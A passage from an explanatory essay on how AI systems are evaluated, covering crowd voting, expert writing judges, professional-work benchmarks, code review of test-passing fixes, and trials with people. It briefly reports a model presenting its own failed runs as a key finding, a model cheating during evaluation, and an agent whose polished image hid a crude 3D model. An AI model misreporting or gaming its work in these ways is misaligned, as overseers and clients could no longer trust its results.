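The researchers took these agreement rates as confirmation that the votes were of decent quality. The rates look less impressive beside the chance figures in the last column, which are not in their paper. GPT-4 Turbo won so often that two people who picked it at these rates without reading the answers would also agree about three quarters of the time. The calculation leaves out ties, and including them could lower the chance figures. The researchers attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

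The votes still identified the better model. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes against Llama 2 and 87% to 89% of the experts'. When one model is much better, careless votes mostly cancel out, but a preference most voters share, such as for long answers, remains however many people vote. It can decide which of two nearly equal models ranks higher.

Surge AI is much more critical. It examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about what would be expected if voters had chosen between the two answers at random. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley test, or with the close match between Arena rankings and benchmark scores. The company doesn't say how it chose the votes, how it counted ties or how often its own raters agreed with one another. It says voters spend two seconds on each decision but gives no timing data.

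Still, it is hard to excuse one of its examples, in which a voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

Organisers can filter out some hasty votes. *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day voting experiment held online and at a conference on language models, counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. Voters also passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off topic. But an off-topic answer is much easier to notice than a plausible false date.

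People do miss false details of that kind. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. These numbers are small, and most of the conversations weren't about facts, which limits how much the errors could distort a general ranking.

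Paying people to look for errors helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that individual annotators of medical answers were likely to miss factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. Adding a second reviewer raises the cost, which is already high. By early 2024, Chatbot Arena was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 free votes a day. Checking that many comparisons at the students' pace would take 50 to 170 hours of work a day.

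### Who decides what good writing is?

People comparing two answers can use a search engine to check the size of a cake pan, but not to determine whether a story is good. When the answers are pieces of writing, the choice of judges can reverse which one is preferred.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers with the same kind of training as the human writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. Judging by the published odds, the trained readers preferred the AI's writing about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%.

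The trained readers also agreed with one another much more. Their agreement on writing quality, corrected for chance, was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this, because general readers' tastes vary. With agreement this low, one general reader's vote barely helps predict the next, although hundreds of votes together show a clear preference.

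When the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the trained readers preferred its passages 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. This suggests the trained readers had not simply been marking down any prose they recognised as machine-written. Clichés explained part of their earlier dislike. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also reports that this kind of training shrank the gap between experts and lay readers on writing quality from 38.7 points to 6.7.

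Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI could write better than people, and *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) shows that differences between the judges may be part of the reason. Average readers tended to favour the AI's texts, while literary experts favoured those of professional writers. The studies also used different models and writers, so differences between the judges can't fully explain the disagreement.

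Whether to rely on trained or general readers depends on who the writing is for. A literary magazine should probably listen to the trained readers. A company that sells bedtime stories has less reason to, because the customers judging its stories are general readers. Expert taste is also a proxy when the goal is to be useful to non-experts.

Surge AI favors expert judges. For Hemingway-bench, its benchmark of AI writing, professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors made more than 5,000 blind comparisons of creative, business and everyday writing. Surge AI argues that a checklist can confirm that a poem has eight lines and is about the moon, but not that anyone would want to read it. The professionals noticed things that a hurried voter could easily miss, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair. They objected to one thank-you note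 for a child's school because it was full of heavy metaphors, when the parent had only wanted to say thank you with a coffee.

The company also reports that the judge model behind a rival writing benchmark agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". This is a poor result, but the judge shouldn't be expected to reach 100%. If Surge AI's writers agree with one another about as well as Chakrabarty's trained readers first did, two of them would make the same choice only about 70% of the time when the options are evenly matched.

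A clear leader on such a benchmark wins by less than its rank suggests. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* page lists Claude Fable 5 first with 1118 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash second with 1075. If the ratings use the usual scale, professional writers would prefer the second model's work to the first's about 44% of the time.

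## Judging finished work and its effect on the user

People can prefer one answer to another when neither is good enough to use. Employers apply a stricter standard, because they need to know whether they can accept a piece of work or will have to redo it. Several research groups now have people judge models' finished reports, designs and programs by that standard. Others measure whether people with a model's help get better results than people without it. These methods come closest to measuring usefulness, but they cost a lot and usually cover few cases.

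### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of it, perhaps partly because benchmarks separate leading models poorly. The gap was much wider on tasks from Epoch's own work, where *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported an average of 65% for Astra and 17 points more for Fable. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

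Epoch had run an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

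The score is the share of rubric criteria that the work meets, and the criteria are those Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In November, people did the marking by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls a score of 65% a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. Nor does 65% mean that the job is two thirds done, since the models may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones.

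One of the October failures would be very hard for a short program to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A script could confirm that the report contained results and a conclusion, but only someone who understood the experiment would see that the conclusion was wrong.

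Epoch's choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If it drops each task that a model masters, no model will do well on the remaining tasks, even if models take over much of the staff's work.

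The sample is also small. Suppose the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average gap would then have a standard error of 30/√11, or about 9 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so Fable's 17-point lead could be luck. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would be about 13 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

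A single attempt per task adds more uncertainty, as an experiment with an older model shows. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and had it write 20 separate programs for the same analysis. Three didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the original field of experts. Two had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Someone who had tried the model once could have concluded that it was a competent statistician or a hopeless one. (Many users would notice an error that size, so the programs that were only slightly wrong may have been more dangerous.)

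Another test of professional work ranks the two leading models in the opposite order. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The gap is about six tasks, so it is weak evidence that Astra is better. Safety filters also stopped both models from attempting some of the biology and cybersecurity tasks, which lowered their scores.

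Kan and colleagues add that OpenAI's newest models are "extremely unpleasant to work with". They reasonably treat this as separate from intelligence, but someone who works with a model all day would probably count how pleasant it is to use as part of its usefulness.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more jobs than Epoch's test. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals, with an average of 14 years' experience, from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. A conference summary gives a total of 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220. Experts choose which output they prefer and explain their choice in writing.

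Perrett and colleagues cite a GDPval result in which GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the human professionals 74.9% of the time. That model is now several versions old, so the best current score is probably higher.

The Remote Labor Index gives a very different impression of the same model. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, built this benchmark with Scale AI from paid freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Together, they took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI.

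Human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they consider the AI's work at least as good. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%.

Both benchmarks measure how often a model's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the difference between 74.9% and 2.5% must come mostly from which tasks each team chose and how it ran and graded them. Many of the freelance projects require using specialised software for 3D design, video or audio. A headline about how often AI "matches professionals" therefore means little unless readers know which work the professionals did.

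Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. Eight months earlier the best score was 2.5%, so Epoch AI's remark that scores are in the low single digits is out of date. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test setup, because the Center gave the newer models more resources and added a second AI agent that criticises each draft. The Center says the criticism improves results.

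An automation rate of 15.8% doesn't show how much money the model would save a client. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every project used the full allowance, each acceptable result would cost about $950, and the client would still have to pick out the acceptable ones. The real cost was lower, because the Center set the limit so that few projects would reach it. The rate also leaves out partial help, although an architect might save hours by correcting a flawed floor plan instead of drawing a new one.

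The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. It adjusted the agent until its acceptance rate for four earlier AI systems matched the human evaluators' rate, then tested it on two newer models.

| AI systems | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
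| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, but its percentages made GPT-5.5 look nearly three times as good as it was.

A judge that looks only at the delivered images can miss bad work. In one bathroom design task, the client wanted photorealistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To catch this, the judge has to open the design file in the right program and look at the geometry. Current AI agents are weak at using such software, so an AI judge shares this weakness with the agents it grades.

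Even perfect grading would leave a gap between these tasks and a real job, because professionals often have to work out what the task is before they can do it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that a model could take over a profession.

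Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests that skill with 50 tax cases and 1,789 files of sometimes contradictory records. In one case, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer. The client hadn't asked about this, but a good accountant would probably have told her.

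### Code that passes its tests

Code can pass its tests and still be unfit for use, even though software is where automatic checking should work best. Programmers already write tests that run code and compare what it does with what it should do. These tests are much closer to the goal than a comma count, because people want code that works.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the difference in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's solutions passed the projects' own tests about 38% of the time. METR reviewed the passing solutions and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged. It estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

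The tests checked whether the code worked, but not whether the model had written adequate tests for its new code, documented it or followed the project's formatting rules, or whether the next programmer could understand it. These things matter to the volunteers who maintain the code for years, but may not matter to a user who needs a program for one afternoon.

METR's own staff did that review, so METR later asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code for three open-source projects. The code came from models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score fixes for real software problems.

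The maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written code that had passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, an inconsistency that METR allowed for in its estimate. In some cases the AI's code broke something the tests didn't cover, so the complaints weren't only about style.

The models may have been able to write acceptable code with feedback. A human programmer normally gets comments from a maintainer and tries again, but the models had no such chance. The newest of them also dated from late 2025. Today's models are much stronger, and maintainers may now accept a much larger share of their passing code. The study still shows that a benchmark score of, say, 60% doesn't guarantee that 60% of a model's fixes are ready to use.

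### Why long tasks are hard to score

METR's best-known measure of progress is the *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

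Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tests on its coding and optimisation tasks, so the human results no longer show how much better one strong model is than another. METR needs longer tasks, but the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and much of a week's work has no checkable answer. METR also sees models improving on tasks that are hard to score, but measuring that improvement takes human judgement.

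Longer tasks also cost more to build. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of measuring how long people take on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two specialists would have to attempt each task, which comes to 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

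Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. Checking takes more work on long tasks, because the model has more opportunities to cheat and the evaluator has more to read.

A time horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate one for the Remote Labor Index and found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

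People can grade AI work on a large scale when the tasks are short enough. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI tends to improve gradually across many tasks instead of suddenly mastering a few. Even at five minutes each, that many evaluations would take 5,000 hours. In that time, experts could grade only 625 pieces of work if each took an eight-hour day.

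### Medical advice with a person in the middle

All of these tests judge what the model produces, but a person then has to use it, and the result can be much worse than the model's own score suggests. The clearest example is a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and described in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.

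The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK doctor-written descriptions of medical situations. Each person had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from Cohere) or whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

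| | Models alone, on average | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people without one. Anyone who had seen only the 94.9% would have expected a great improvement.

The conversations suggest several reasons. People often left out symptoms the model needed to know. Models also mentioned several possible conditions, and people didn't always pick the right one. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

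The comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat, because the models working alone received the full description, written by doctors, while the participants had to pass it on in their own words. The participants were also playing a part, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. Even on their own, the models weren't very good at choosing what the patient should do, which probably matters most to the patient.

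Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper test in which another language model played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted how the real people would do. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore release it with too much confidence.

The three models in the trial are now out of date. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which could help a lot. But their high scores on medical benchmarks don't show that the problem has gone away, because the older models already named a relevant condition nearly every time when they had the full description. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the trial with new models and new people.

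### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Developers often report how fast a model works. OpenAI, for example, says that in simulations GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with about 75 minutes for its older GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. These figures measure the model's time, but a user also spends time explaining the task, waiting for the result and checking it, which only a trial with people can measure.

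METR ran such a trial in early 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

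Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. A survey or a thumbs-up button would have recorded a benefit that didn't exist, so asking users whether a tool helped them can't replace measuring its effect.

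The programmers in the trial knew their projects unusually well, which left the AI less to contribute, and many had never used Cursor before. A newcomer to the same project might have saved a lot of time.

METR no longer thinks the slowdown describes current tools. It began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

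METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because of who took part and which tasks they chose. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most, and this problem gets worse for such trials as models improve.

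METR has since looked for other designs, including estimating time savings from coding agents' transcripts. In the latest of these, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, all participants worked on the same task, which was to speed up a program for training a language model. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

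People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Everyone used AI and nobody could hold back a task, so the design avoids the main problems of the previous trial. A program can also measure the result fairly, because running time is exactly what the user wants to reduce.

The trial had no group working unaided, so it shows how much better one model is than another, but not how much either helps. One optimisation task can't represent a programmer's whole job, and METR describes the study as a pilot. It was also slightly out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2. A company choosing a model that week would have had benchmark scores for the new version, but a trial result only for a model it might no longer want to buy.
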